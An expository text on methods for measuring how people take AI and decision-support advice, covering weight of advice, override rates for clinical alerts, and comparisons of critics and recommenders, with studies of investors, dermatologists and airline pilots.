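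Semantic scores for text can have a high baseline. People who had seen the AI's ideas scored 0.676 and people who hadn't scored 0.642, so the first score alone is not strong evidence that people absorbed those ideas. The lack of a significant increase doesn't prove that people ignored the content either. Of the 37 participants who reported using the suggestion, 22 said it had given them direction and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. A general measure of meaning may give two essays on the same story similar scores whether or not they make the same argument.

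Word overlap has the opposite fault, because it misses ideas that people put into their own words. Suppose the AI wrote "The policeman chose duty over friendship" and a participant wrote "Duty mattered more to him than friendship". The two sentences make the same point but share only two of their eleven distinct words, which gives a score of 0.18.

The denominator of word overlap also depends on the length of both texts. If the AI's answer contains 300 different words and a participant's text contains 100, all of them from the AI's answer, word overlap is 0.33. Dividing the shared words by the participant's 100 would give 1. The investor's long lists raise the same problem, and a study could report both figures.

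Nearly all of the effect came from the analytical task, in which participants saw a complete answer. In the creative task they saw only key points and a proposed structure, and sentiment match was the only measure that rose significantly. Welzel and Vincent conclude that the form of the help made the difference, which is plausible because a finished answer offers more sentences to borrow. But the tasks themselves could also explain the result, since each form of help was given for only one task. Giving both forms of help for both tasks would separate the two explanations.

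### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have counted accepted and rejected advice for decades, though most of it comes from fairly simple software. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another the patient is taking, an alert appears on the screen. The doctor can change the prescription or *override* the alert and continue. The override rate is the share of alerts that doctors override, or 100% minus the acceptance rate.

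An acceptance rate for these alerts measures something different from an acceptance rate for fund recommendations. The doctor has already entered a prescription, and an alert appears only when the software flags a problem with it. The acceptance rate is therefore a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the advice. Cases where the doctor and the software already agree can't inflate it, because they produce no alert.

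Doctors override most of these alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled the published studies of interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their paper, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

It is much less clear whether the overrides were justified. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of alert and found a similar spread. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts.

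Pharmacists, physicians or nurses usually made these judgments by checking the doctor's stated reason against the patient's chart and published guidelines. Raters within a study agreed well, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. But each research team developed its own criteria, so this agreement doesn't make results comparable across teams. Some of the wide range in results probably comes from differences between the teams' criteria rather than between the doctors.

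An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues summarise, doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones.

Few researchers measure whether users were right to override a suggestion. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that override and acceptance rates were among the most common measures, but only three reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several harmless reasons for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and bad timing, and advises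 managers not to rely on a single override rate.

The mix of patients also affects the rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% in emergency departments and 43% in rheumatology. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and subtracting those cases from the totals gives 96% for all other patients. Many doctors presumably saw little reason to stop a drug that a patient had already tolerated. A clinic with more patients who had taken these painkillers before would therefore record a lower acceptance rate for the same alert.

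An override can also hide partial acceptance, much as an adjacent treatment does in the sepsis experiment. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 6,551. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). Doctors who gave these reasons kept the drug but said they would take a precaution the alert recommended. The acceptance rate is 8% if their overrides count as rejections and 63% if they count as partial acceptance. Some doctors may have picked a reason just to close the alert, so a researcher would have to check patients' records for a later blood test or a changed dose to find out how many followed the advice.

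## Measuring influence on numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much of the AI's advice a user accepts, not just whether they accept it. The usual measure, *weight of advice*, is easy to calculate, but it is unreliable when the user and the AI nearly agree, and its average can hide how individuals behaved.

### From two estimates to a weight

Suppose the investor expects a fund to be worth $100 a share in five years. An AI then forecasts $140, and she settles on $110. We can treat her final estimate *F* as a mixture of her initial estimate *I* and the advice *A*, in which the advice has a share *w*:

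$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A$$

Subtracting *I* from both sides gives *F* − *I* = *w*(*A* − *I*), so

$$w = \frac{F-I}{A-I} = \frac{110-100}{140-100} = 0.25$$

The weight of advice measures how far a user moves from her first estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. A weight of 0 means that she kept her own estimate, 0.25 means that she moved a quarter of the way, and 1 means that she took the AI's. Because the weight is a share, researchers can compare it across estimates in dollars, kilometres and calories.

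As with plan deviation, some of the change may come from users reconsidering on their own. If users in her position move from $100 to $110 on average, and a control group that sees no forecast moves from $100 to $104, the AI accounts for $6 of the change, and the weight due to the AI is 6/40, or 0.15.

### Where the ratio breaks down

The table shows five answers, each with an initial estimate of $100, and two common ways of handling the awkward ones.

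| Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | After truncating to 0–1 | After dropping values outside 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | $110 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $140 | $120 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $102 | $106 | 3.00 | 1.00 | – |
| $140 | $90 | −0.25 | 0.00 | – |
| $100 | $105 | undefined | – | – |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

A $10 change in the first row produces a weight of 0.25, while a smaller change of $6 in the third row produces a weight of 3 because the advice was only $2 away from the user's initial estimate. In the fourth row, the weight is negative because the user moved away from the advice. In the last row, the advice matched the user's initial estimate, so the formula divides by zero.

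Researchers have to leave out the undefined cases, so the average, like switch fraction, covers only disagreements. This can distort comparisons between groups. If experts agree exactly with the AI more often than novices do, the experts' average will cover fewer questions, and probably harder ones.

Researchers commonly truncate weights that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, set negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, and note that such values usually make up less than 5% of cases. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that setting negative weights to 0 biases results towards finding that people take advice. They consider this bias generally small, because most final estimates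 lie between the initial estimate and the advice.

It can be large when the advice is close to the user's initial estimate, though. Suppose a user starts at $100 and ignores the AI but wavers, raising her estimate by $10 half the time and lowering it by $10 the other half. With advice of $140, her weights are 0.25 and −0.25, which correctly average zero. Truncation raises the average to 0.125, and dropping the negative values raises it to 0.25. With advice of $110, her weights are 1 and −1. Truncation then gives an average of 0.5, and dropping the negative values gives 1, so she appears to adopt the advice fully even though it had no effect on her.

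Truncating at 1 lowers the average. That is sensible when a tiny denominator has produced a weight of 3, but it can also reduce reasonable weights when the estimate is a probability. If a user is 60% sure of an answer and an AI with independent evidence is 70% sure of the same answer, their combined evidence justifies about 78%, assuming the two possible answers were equally likely at the outset. The user's weight of advice would then be about 1.8. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) limited weights to between −5 and 5 instead, because they wanted to capture people who become more confident than the advice. With these wider limits, a few extreme values can dominate an average, as when one weight of 5 and nine weights of 0 average 0.5.

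### Whether people move, and how far

Different sets of ordinary weights can also average 0.5. If ten investors with initial estimates of $100 all answer $120 after seeing a forecast of $140, their average weight is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if five of them stay at $100 and five copy the $140 forecast. If the fund turns out to be worth $120, all ten investors are exactly right in the first case and each is wrong by $20 in the second.

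This mixture is realistic. Schultze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people most often either chose one of the two estimates or averaged them, and in which people's weights for the same advisor varied between 0 and 1. The two groups may therefore be groups of answers rather than people, since the same investor can copy the AI's estimate once and ignore it the next time. A histogram of the weights will show the mixture.

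Vodrahalli and colleagues measured separately whether people changed their responses after seeing advice and how far they changed them. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online post, or whether a person in census data earned at least $50,000 a year. Each question had two possible answers, and people marked on a slider how sure they were of one or the other. They then saw advice and could move the slider. Some people believed the advice came from an AI and others believed it came from humans, but the researchers had made all of it from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. They told everyone the source was 80% accurate.

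The *activation rate* is the share of answers that people changed after seeing the advice. To exclude accidental movements, the researchers counted only changes of at least the width of the slider's knob, which is 3.5% of the slider's length.

| Task | Activation rate, advice labelled AI | Activation rate, advice labelled human | Source that participants expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52.3% | 46.0% | AI |
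| Cities | 54.5% | 48.2% | AI |
| Income | 47.5% | 41.8% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 34.0% | 39.8% | Humans |

People were more likely to change their answers when the label named the source they thought was better at the task. Among the answers that changed, the weights for the two labels did not differ significantly in any of the four tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use advice (activation) and then decide how much to change their answer (integration), and that the source mainly affects activation. The nonsignificant results don't rule out an effect on integration, but the pattern across tasks supports their interpretation.

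When users who don't change their estimates have a weight of zero, the average weight is the activation rate multiplied by the average weight among those who do. An activation rate of 60% and an average weight of 0.5 among those users gives 0.30, and so does a rate of 40% with an average of 0.75. A designer would respond differently to the two cases. In the second, most users disregard the AI, so improving the forecast's wording may matter less than giving them a reason to consider it.

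Activation also has weaknesses. It counts movement away from the advice as well as towards it. People who are already almost certain start near the end of the slider, so they can't move far enough to count if the advice agrees with them. The activation rate also depends on the threshold, so rates from studies with different thresholds aren't comparable.

The same researchers also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a real image-recognition model. Activation was 29.7% when the advice was labeled as AI and 29.8% when it was labeled as human. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers, but experience had no significant association with the size of the change. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

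Activation still groups people who copy the advice with people who compromise. A *dual hurdle model* separates them with a second yes-or-no step. The first step estimates the chance that a person keeps the initial estimate, and the second estimates the chance that someone who moves adopts the advice outright. The average degree of compromise is then calculated from the remaining answers only. If 40 of 100 answers are unchanged, 20 match the AI's advice and 40 are compromises with an average weight of 0.4, the overall average is (20 × 1 + 40 × 0.4) / 100, or 0.36. Reporting the 40, the 20 and the 0.4 is much more informative than reporting only the 0.36.

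### Advice that is close or far away

How far people move also depends on how far the advice is from their first estimate. Schultze and colleagues studied this in six experiments with 27 to 104 people each. Participants estimated the distances between European capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of events in German history. They believed the advice came from other people, but a computer generated it from their own answers. In the first experiment, the advice was 5% to 75% higher or lower than each participant's estimate, and some later experiments used differences of up to 150%.

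Schultze and colleagues found that people give little weight to advice that is very close to their own opinion. The weight rises steeply as the distance grows and then declines slowly. Earlier researchers had concluded that it only falls with distance. In the combined data, the fitted curve peaks when the advice is about 64% away from the initial estimate. On this curve, the weight rises by about 0.16 between distances of 5% and 60%, and falls by only about 0.05 from the peak to 150%. The rise appeared in every experiment. The fall was statistically significant in only three of them and not in the combined data, so the evidence for it is weaker.

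The weight of close advice was low mainly because people ignored it altogether. In the first experiment, they kept their estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a small enough difference as no difference. Rounding might also contribute, since someone who estimates in hundreds of kilometres has little reason to adjust by 50. But people who estimated historical dates, where rounding is probably less common, also ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time. Close advice did make people more confident, which weight of advice can't measure.

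Advice with a lower weight can still change an estimate more if it is further from that estimate. If someone's estimate is 1,000 km, a weight of 0.4 on advice of 1,200 km moves it by 80 km, while a weight of 0.3 on advice of 2,000 km moves it by 300 km. In all six experiments, the average change kept growing as the advice got further from the initial estimate, so a paper should report both the weight and the change in the original units.

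The distance between the advice and the user's initial estimate can also make comparisons between AIs misleading. An accurate AI will often give an estimate within 5% of a skilled user's, which the user will often ignore. A worse AI whose estimate is 50% away may get a higher weight of advice without being any more persuasive. Generating advice at fixed distances, as Schultze and colleagues did, removes this problem. But, as they acknowledge, researchers can't use artificial advice to judge whether people were right to weight it as they did.

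### The average across 129 data sets

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants in total. The pooled weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), which means that people moved 39% of the way towards the advice on average.

The narrow interval shows the uncertainty about the average, but individual results vary much more. Almost none of that variation came from chance differences between samples. The published variances are 0.012 within data sets and 0.015 between them, which together give a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the true weights follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.07 and 0.71, so a new study that finds 0.2 or 0.6 would not be unusual.

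Descriptions of the advisor explained part of this variation. The average weight was 48% when the description suggested high-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low-quality advice. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people hardly distinguish between neutral and poor advisors, although the difference was significant in one of their models (*p* = 0.037). When the description was neutral, the weight was 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts, and 35% on questions with a definite answer. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no detectable difference.

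They also write that only the advisor's perceived accuracy, and not the actual accuracy of the advice, had an effect of its own. The evidence for this is thin because they left actual accuracy out of the model that compared the predictors, having established it for only 35% of the results.

The true average may be lower than 0.39. The results showed signs of publication bias, with too few studies reporting low weights, and truncating negative weights also raises the average. The figure is also not a benchmark for current AI systems. Bailey and colleagues finished searching for studies in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the research they collected used one-off, anonymous advice, and a chatbot that explains its forecast and answers questions about it could have a very different effect.

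### A regression instead of a ratio

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, argue that ratios cause measurement problems and restrict researchers to one kind of experiment. They propose estimating the weight with a regression, a statistical model that finds the weights that best predict people's final estimates. An earlier conference poster by Rebholz (2023) and the same two colleagues gives the equation for person *i* and question *j*:

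$$F_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,A_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\,I_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$$\omega_{ij} = \beta_0 + \alpha_i^{S} + \alpha_j^{T} + \beta_{Src}\,Src_i$$

In the first line, *F*, *A* and *I* are again the final estimate, the advice and the initial estimate, and ω is the weight of advice. The new term, ε, is the part of the final estimate that the mixture doesn't account for, which might come from wavering or a typing error. The second line breaks ω into parts. β<sub>0</sub> is the baseline weight, α<sub>i</sub> is how much more or less weight this person gives to advice than others do, and α<sub>j</sub> is how much more or less weight advice gets on this question than on others. *Src* records whether the advice came from an AI or a human, and β<sub>Src</sub> is how much the source changes the weight. Such a model is called *mixed-effects* because it combines effects that apply to everyone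 with deviations for particular people and questions.

Rearranging the first line shows why the ratio is unstable:

$$\frac{F-I}{A-I} = \omega + \frac{\varepsilon}{A-I}$$

The ratio equals the weight plus an error that grows as the advice gets closer to the user's first estimate. A random change of $5 in the final estimate adds 0.125 to the ratio when the advice is $40 away and 2.5 when it is $2 away. The regression doesn't divide by the distance, so it can keep every answer without truncating any.

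The simplest version of the regression gives everyone the same weight, which we can calculate by hand:

$$\omega = \frac{\sum (A-I)(F-I)}{\sum (A-I)^2}$$

For the five answers in the earlier table, the regression gives 812/4,804, or 0.17, compared with averages of 0.88, 0.44 and 0.38 from the ratios. It counts movement away from the advice as negative and gives an answer with a distance of $40 as much weight as 400 answers with a distance of $2. The case where the user and the AI agreed exactly stays in the data but has no effect on the result.

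With this solution, the single figure mostly describes how people respond to distant advice, because distant advice dominates the result and people tend to weight advice differently at different distances. A researcher can correct for this by adding distance to the second line as another influence on the weight.

The second line also lets researchers test several explanations at once. Rebholz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which experts and laypeople received the same advice from either an algorithm or a person. Laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, while experts gave less weight to advice in general and didn't distinguish between the two sources.

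The regression can also give each of several pieces of advice its own weight, with the remaining weight going to the initial estimate. If the investor saw forecasts from three AIs, the regression could estimate how much she relied on each. A single ratio can't do this, because an estimate that moves towards one forecast often moves towards the others too. Rebholz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people received three pieces of advice at once, and found no evidence that people weighted the three differently.

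Another version needs no initial estimate. Rebholz and colleagues applied it to experiments in which each person received the previous person's estimate and could revise it, and modelled the result as *F* = ω*A* + ε. The same formula can be applied to a recommending assistant whose users see its forecast straight away, but ω then no longer measures influence. If an accurate AI values two funds at $140 and $70, and a well-informed investor who never sees these forecasts says $138 and $71, the formula gives ω = 0.99 although the AI had no effect on her. This measure therefore needs a no-AI control, just as counts of matching choices do.

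The method also works when people receive evidence instead of another person's estimate. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024), in *Time for an Update*, asked 297 people how likely 20 psychological hypotheses were to be true, such as that hungry people are more cooperative. Participants then saw invented results from four to twelve studies of each hypothesis and gave a new answer. They updated their beliefs more when there were more studies and when they trusted psychological science, and less when they considered themselves expert in the area. Researchers could use the same method to study an AI that presents evidence without giving its own estimate.

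A histogram is still needed alongside a regression, because someone who copies the AI on half the questions and ignores it on the other half will get a weight of about 0.5.

### What the weight should be

Many researchers treat 0.5 as the rational weight and anything less as a failure to use advice properly. Bailey and colleagues, for example, compare their 39% with 50%. In 2025, Schultze and Chen still listed the underuse of advice as a robust finding of laboratory research. The usual explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's.

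The benchmark comes from the statistics of averaging. Suppose the user's errors have a variance of σ<sub>I</sub><sup>2</sup> and the AI's have a variance of σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>, where variance is the average squared error. If neither is systematically too high or too low and their errors are independent, the variance of a mixture is (1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>σ<sub>I</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sup>2</sup>σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

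$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

When the user and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and the variance of the mixture is half that of either estimate. When they aren't, the best weight changes quickly:

| Typical size of the AI's errors compared with the user's | Best weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.80 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 25% larger | 0.39 |
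| Twice as large | 0.20 |

The pooled weight of 0.39 would therefore be right for advisors whose errors are typically 25% larger than the user's. Bailey and colleagues note that a rational weight might exceed 50% when the advice seems high-quality.

Independence matters too, because an investor and an AI that have read the same optimistic news will tend to make the same mistakes. If they are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's estimate is still 0.5, but averaging helps less. If the AI's errors are half the size of the investor's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight rises from 0.80 to 1, so the investor would do best to copy the AI.

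A researcher therefore can't call a weight too high or too low without knowing how accurate the user and the AI are on that kind of question, and how often they make the same mistakes. For a five-year forecast, that means waiting for the outcome or testing the user and the AI on past cases. If the investor is choosing what share of her savings to put into a fund, there may be no correct figure to compare her choice with, and the weight measures only how far she moved toward the AI's figure.

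## Comparing a critic with a recommender

In the fund study, plan deviation was about 23% with the critic and suggestion adoption was about 45% with the recommender. The critic could still have had more influence, because these are different measures. To find out which assistant changes decisions more, a researcher has to score both in the same way and compare each with no assistant.

### Why ranking the two percentages fails

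The two measures can give very different figures for the same session, because plan deviation starts from the user's list and suggestion adoption from the AI's. Suppose an investor plans to buy funds A, B, C and D. A recommender suggests A, B, C and E, and she buys those four. Her suggestion adoption is 100%, but her plan deviation is 25%.

Plan deviation includes changes of mind that would have happened without the critic, and suggestion adoption includes purchases that would have happened without the recommender. Reicherts and colleagues had no data on how common either was. If 3 of the critic's 23 points and 35 of the recommender's 45 would have occurred anyway, the critic's effect was 20 points and the recommender's was 10. If those figures were 18 and 15 instead, the effects were 5 and 30 points. The published percentages are consistent with both cases.

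When the user and the AI already agree, plan deviation is low and suggestion adoption is high. If a critic approves an investor's plan and she carries it out, her plan deviation is zero. If a recommender suggests the same funds she had planned to buy and she buys them, her suggestion adoption is 100%, though neither assistant changed what she bought. Skilled investors who use two equally competent assistants will often agree with both, so the recommender will appear far more influential only because the two assistants are scored with different measures.

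### One score for three groups

In a fair comparison, everyone first records a plan. The software then randomly gives each person a critique, a recommendation or nothing, and everyone makes their final choices after the same interval. The researcher applies one change score, such as plan deviation or the share of money moved, to all three groups. The results might look like this:

| Group | Choices changed from the plan | Effect of the AI |
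|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15% | – |
| Critique | 23% | 8 points |
| Recommendation | 30% | 15 points |

In this invented example, the recommender produced more change than the critic. We could see that without the no-AI group, but we need that group to know how large each effect is. The recommender's raw score is only about a third higher than the critic's, but its effect is nearly twice as large. If people without AI had changed 22% of their choices, the effects would have been 1 percentage point for the critic and 8 for the recommender.

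An effect can also be negative. If a critic mostly reassures people, they might change only 10% of their choices, compared with 15% for people without AI. Someone who looked only at plan deviation would think this critic prompted a few changes, when on balance it prevented some.

Detecting such differences takes many participants. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference between the two assistants would run from about 0 to 14 points. A researcher would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

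Both assistants should use the same model. Otherwise, differences in the quality of the help will be mixed with differences in its form. The researcher also has to decide whether to give the recommender the user's plan. A recommender that has the plan may start to resemble the older comparative critics, while one without it has less information than the critic. Either choice can be reasonable, but the paper should state which was used.

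A critic and a recommender also need equally favourable introductions, because praise for the AI in the instructions could make people more willing to follow its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a personal-finance experiment, people chose one of four or five options, saw the AI's response and then gave a final answer. The control group, which also received AI advice, read in its instructions that the AI's approach had been shown to "produce better downstream decisions".

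The main drawback of the three-group design is that participants use the recommender only after they have thought about the decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, cites earlier findings that people may accept recommendations less often after making an initial decision. The 15 points may therefore understate the recommender's effect in ordinary use, whereas the critic's 8 points were measured with people using it as they normally would. The researcher can measure the recommender's effect in ordinary use by adding the two groups without a plan from the earlier four-group design.

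### A recommender, an analyzer and a devil's advocate

Ma and colleagues came close to this design in their news-sorting experiment, because all participants answered first and the researchers applied the same measures to three kinds of assistant. The *Recommender* named the most likely category for each news item and highlighted words for and against it. The *Analyzer* highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as plausible, but didn't choose between them. The *Devil's Advocate* highlighted only words that counted against the participant's answer and marked one alternative to consider.

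Each person sorted 20 items with one of these assistants. Some worked with a model that was right on 90% of the items, others with one that was right on 65%, and the researchers told them their model's accuracy. The combinations of assistant and accuracy gave six groups of slightly more than 20 people each. In a pilot study, people's own accuracy was about 80%.

Ma and colleagues calculated the switch fraction and two error rates. They defined over-reliance as the share of wrong final answers among the items the model got wrong, and under-reliance as the share of wrong final answers among the items it got right.

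| Measure | With the 90% model | With the 65% model |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | Highest with the Recommender | Highest with the Recommender |
| Over-reliance | Lower with the Devil's Advocate than with the Analyzer | Lower with the Analyzer and the Devil's Advocate than with the Recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the Recommender | Highest with the Devil's Advocate |
| Final accuracy | Highest with the Recommender | Highest with the Analyzer, though significantly higher only than with the Devil's Advocate |

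The Recommender led the most people to take the model's answer, which helped when the model was more accurate than they were. The over-reliance figures are less reliable. The 90% model was wrong on only two items, so each participant's over-reliance score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Both error rates also include mistakes the AI didn't cause. A person who is right 80% of the time and ignores the AI would score about 20% on each, if the items the model got wrong were no harder for people than the rest.

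The switch fraction has an unusual meaning for the Devil's Advocate, which objected to every first answer, including those the model agreed with. When a participant's first answer differed from the model's, the objections could move her to the model's answer, and this counted as a switch to agree with the AI. The switch fraction covers only these initial disagreements, so it omits changes made when her first answer matched the model's and the objections could only move her away from it.

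Suppose a participant's first answers match the model's on 14 of the 20 items. A recommender leads her to adopt the model's answer on three of the other six. A devil's advocate does the same, but also leads her to abandon three of the 14 answers that matched.

| Measure | Recommender | Devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Agreement fraction | 17 of 20 (85%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
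| Answers changed | 3 of 20 (15%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The devil's advocate changed twice as many answers, yet the switch fractions are equal. The user's agreement with the model was 70% both before and after she heard the objections, so the agreement fraction would show no effect from the devil's advocate. The share of answers changed is the better measure here because it depends only on the user's first and final choices, which is also why it suits the three-group design.

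In the real experiment, then, the Recommender's higher switch fraction doesn't prove that it changed more answers. We also can't tell how many answers people would have changed without AI, because every group had an assistant. Participants were reluctant to keep working with the Devil's Advocate, whichever model it used, and an assistant that people stop using won't change many decisions in practice, even if it changed many in an experiment.

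The 2024 study used older text classifiers that could only highlight words. A current language model could write an argument against the user's answer, which might be much more persuasive.

### Recommendations compared with no AI

Researchers can also compare assistants without asking anyone for a plan. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, randomly assigned 290 people to five groups. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation, an approach known as *hypothesis-driven* support. Like a critic, this approach leaves the user to find an answer, but it isn't a critic because it doesn't respond to a recorded plan.

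The AI's output came from GPT-4, and Benk and Miller prepared it in advance so that it was right 70% of the time. They scored all five groups using *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell "yes" cases from "no" cases from how much evidence they want before they answer "yes". If *H* is the share of real themes a person reports and *F* is the share of absent themes she wrongly reports, then

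$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

*Z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling the cases apart, and a lower *c* means they say "yes" on less evidence.

Suppose a cautious person reports 60% of the real themes and 20% of the absent ones, while a less cautious person reports 80% and 40%. If half of the items contain the theme, both people are right 70% of the time, and both have a *d′* of 1.09, even though the first misses more real themes and the second reports more absent ones. The difference appears in *c*, which is 0.29 for the first person and −0.29 for the second.

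Benk and Miller found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups. Compared with people without AI, *c* was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tool. It was 0.09 lower in the hypothesis-driven group, but this difference was not significant. They conclude that recommendations lower people's standards of evidence and that hypothesis-driven support preserves them.

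The first conclusion has better support than the second. The 0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true effect of hypothesis-driven support could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 0.21. That range includes the fall of 0.19 for a recommendation alone. Benk and Miller compare each group with the no-AI group but don't report a test comparing these two groups directly.

Because participants could see the recommendation before they had settled on an answer, the researchers can't tell which ones changed their minds. The measure also needs yes-or-no questions with known answers, so it wouldn't work for the investor's portfolio.

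*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* compared a summary of relevant information, the same kind of summary with recommendations, and no AI. The summary with recommendations improved decisions, while the summary alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The study suggests that recommendations that conflicted with people's first ideas made them reconsider. A recommender can therefore act like a critic when it disagrees with a user who already has a view. In the three-group design, it would help to report results separately for people whose plans did and didn't match the recommendation.

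### Two studies of airline pilots

Researchers were comparing such designs long before language models. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a program for changing a flight's route in bad weather. In the simplest version, pilots sketched their own routes and the program calculated the time and fuel required. This feedback on the user's own plan loosely resembles a critique. The second version could also find a route on request, within limits that the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third did all this and also suggested a route automatically.

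The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route in two of the four cases.

| Case | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, a reasonable route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3, a poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The pilots who could only sketch never saw the computer's route, so they serve as a control group. In Case 1, suggestions raised the share who chose that route from 20% to 90%. In Case 3, the computer suggested flying between two severe storms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion automatically accepted it, but one of the ten who never saw it chose the same route. Subtracting the control group's rate reduces the apparent effect from 40 percentage points to 30. With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

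The middle column may understate the computer's influence. The program suggested a different route to pilots who allowed light turbulence and rain, and any pilot who followed that suggestion appears in the table as having chosen another route.

Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for what happened. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored more than one way around the storms, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch. Several pilots with suggestions rejected a western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then chose the computer's eastern route, which was a poor plan, without considering how uncertain the forecast was.

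The program's influence was harmful in another case but useful in Case 2. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than the northern one, because of headwinds that some of them had not checked. At most one of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes chose it.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots through three emergencies in a flight simulator. Eight pilots received recommendations for where to land. Another eight had *continuous support*, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. A third group had both, and the last had a plain table of information and no AI. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than a machine-learning model.

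In the first two emergencies, all eight pilots who had only recommendations chose the recommended airport, so suggestion adoption was 100%. But seven of the eight pilots without AI also chose it each time. In the second emergency, at least six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind.

The third emergency was a better test. Hamburg airport had closed, and the system recommended Hanover without accounting for the many other flights that would divert there. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic.

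| Version | Chose Hanover | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 62.5 points |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 37.5 points |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 25 points |

Only the group given recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI (one-sided *p* = 0.02). But the study doesn't show that recommendations influenced pilots more than continuous support did, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as six versus four about 60% of the time.

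Continuous support has no adoption score because it makes no suggestions, but it may still have steered pilots towards Hanover. It used red to mark slightly wet runways at some alternative airports, including Berlin. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe. Comparing pilots' final choices with those of a no-AI group can detect this kind of influence, which an adoption count would miss.

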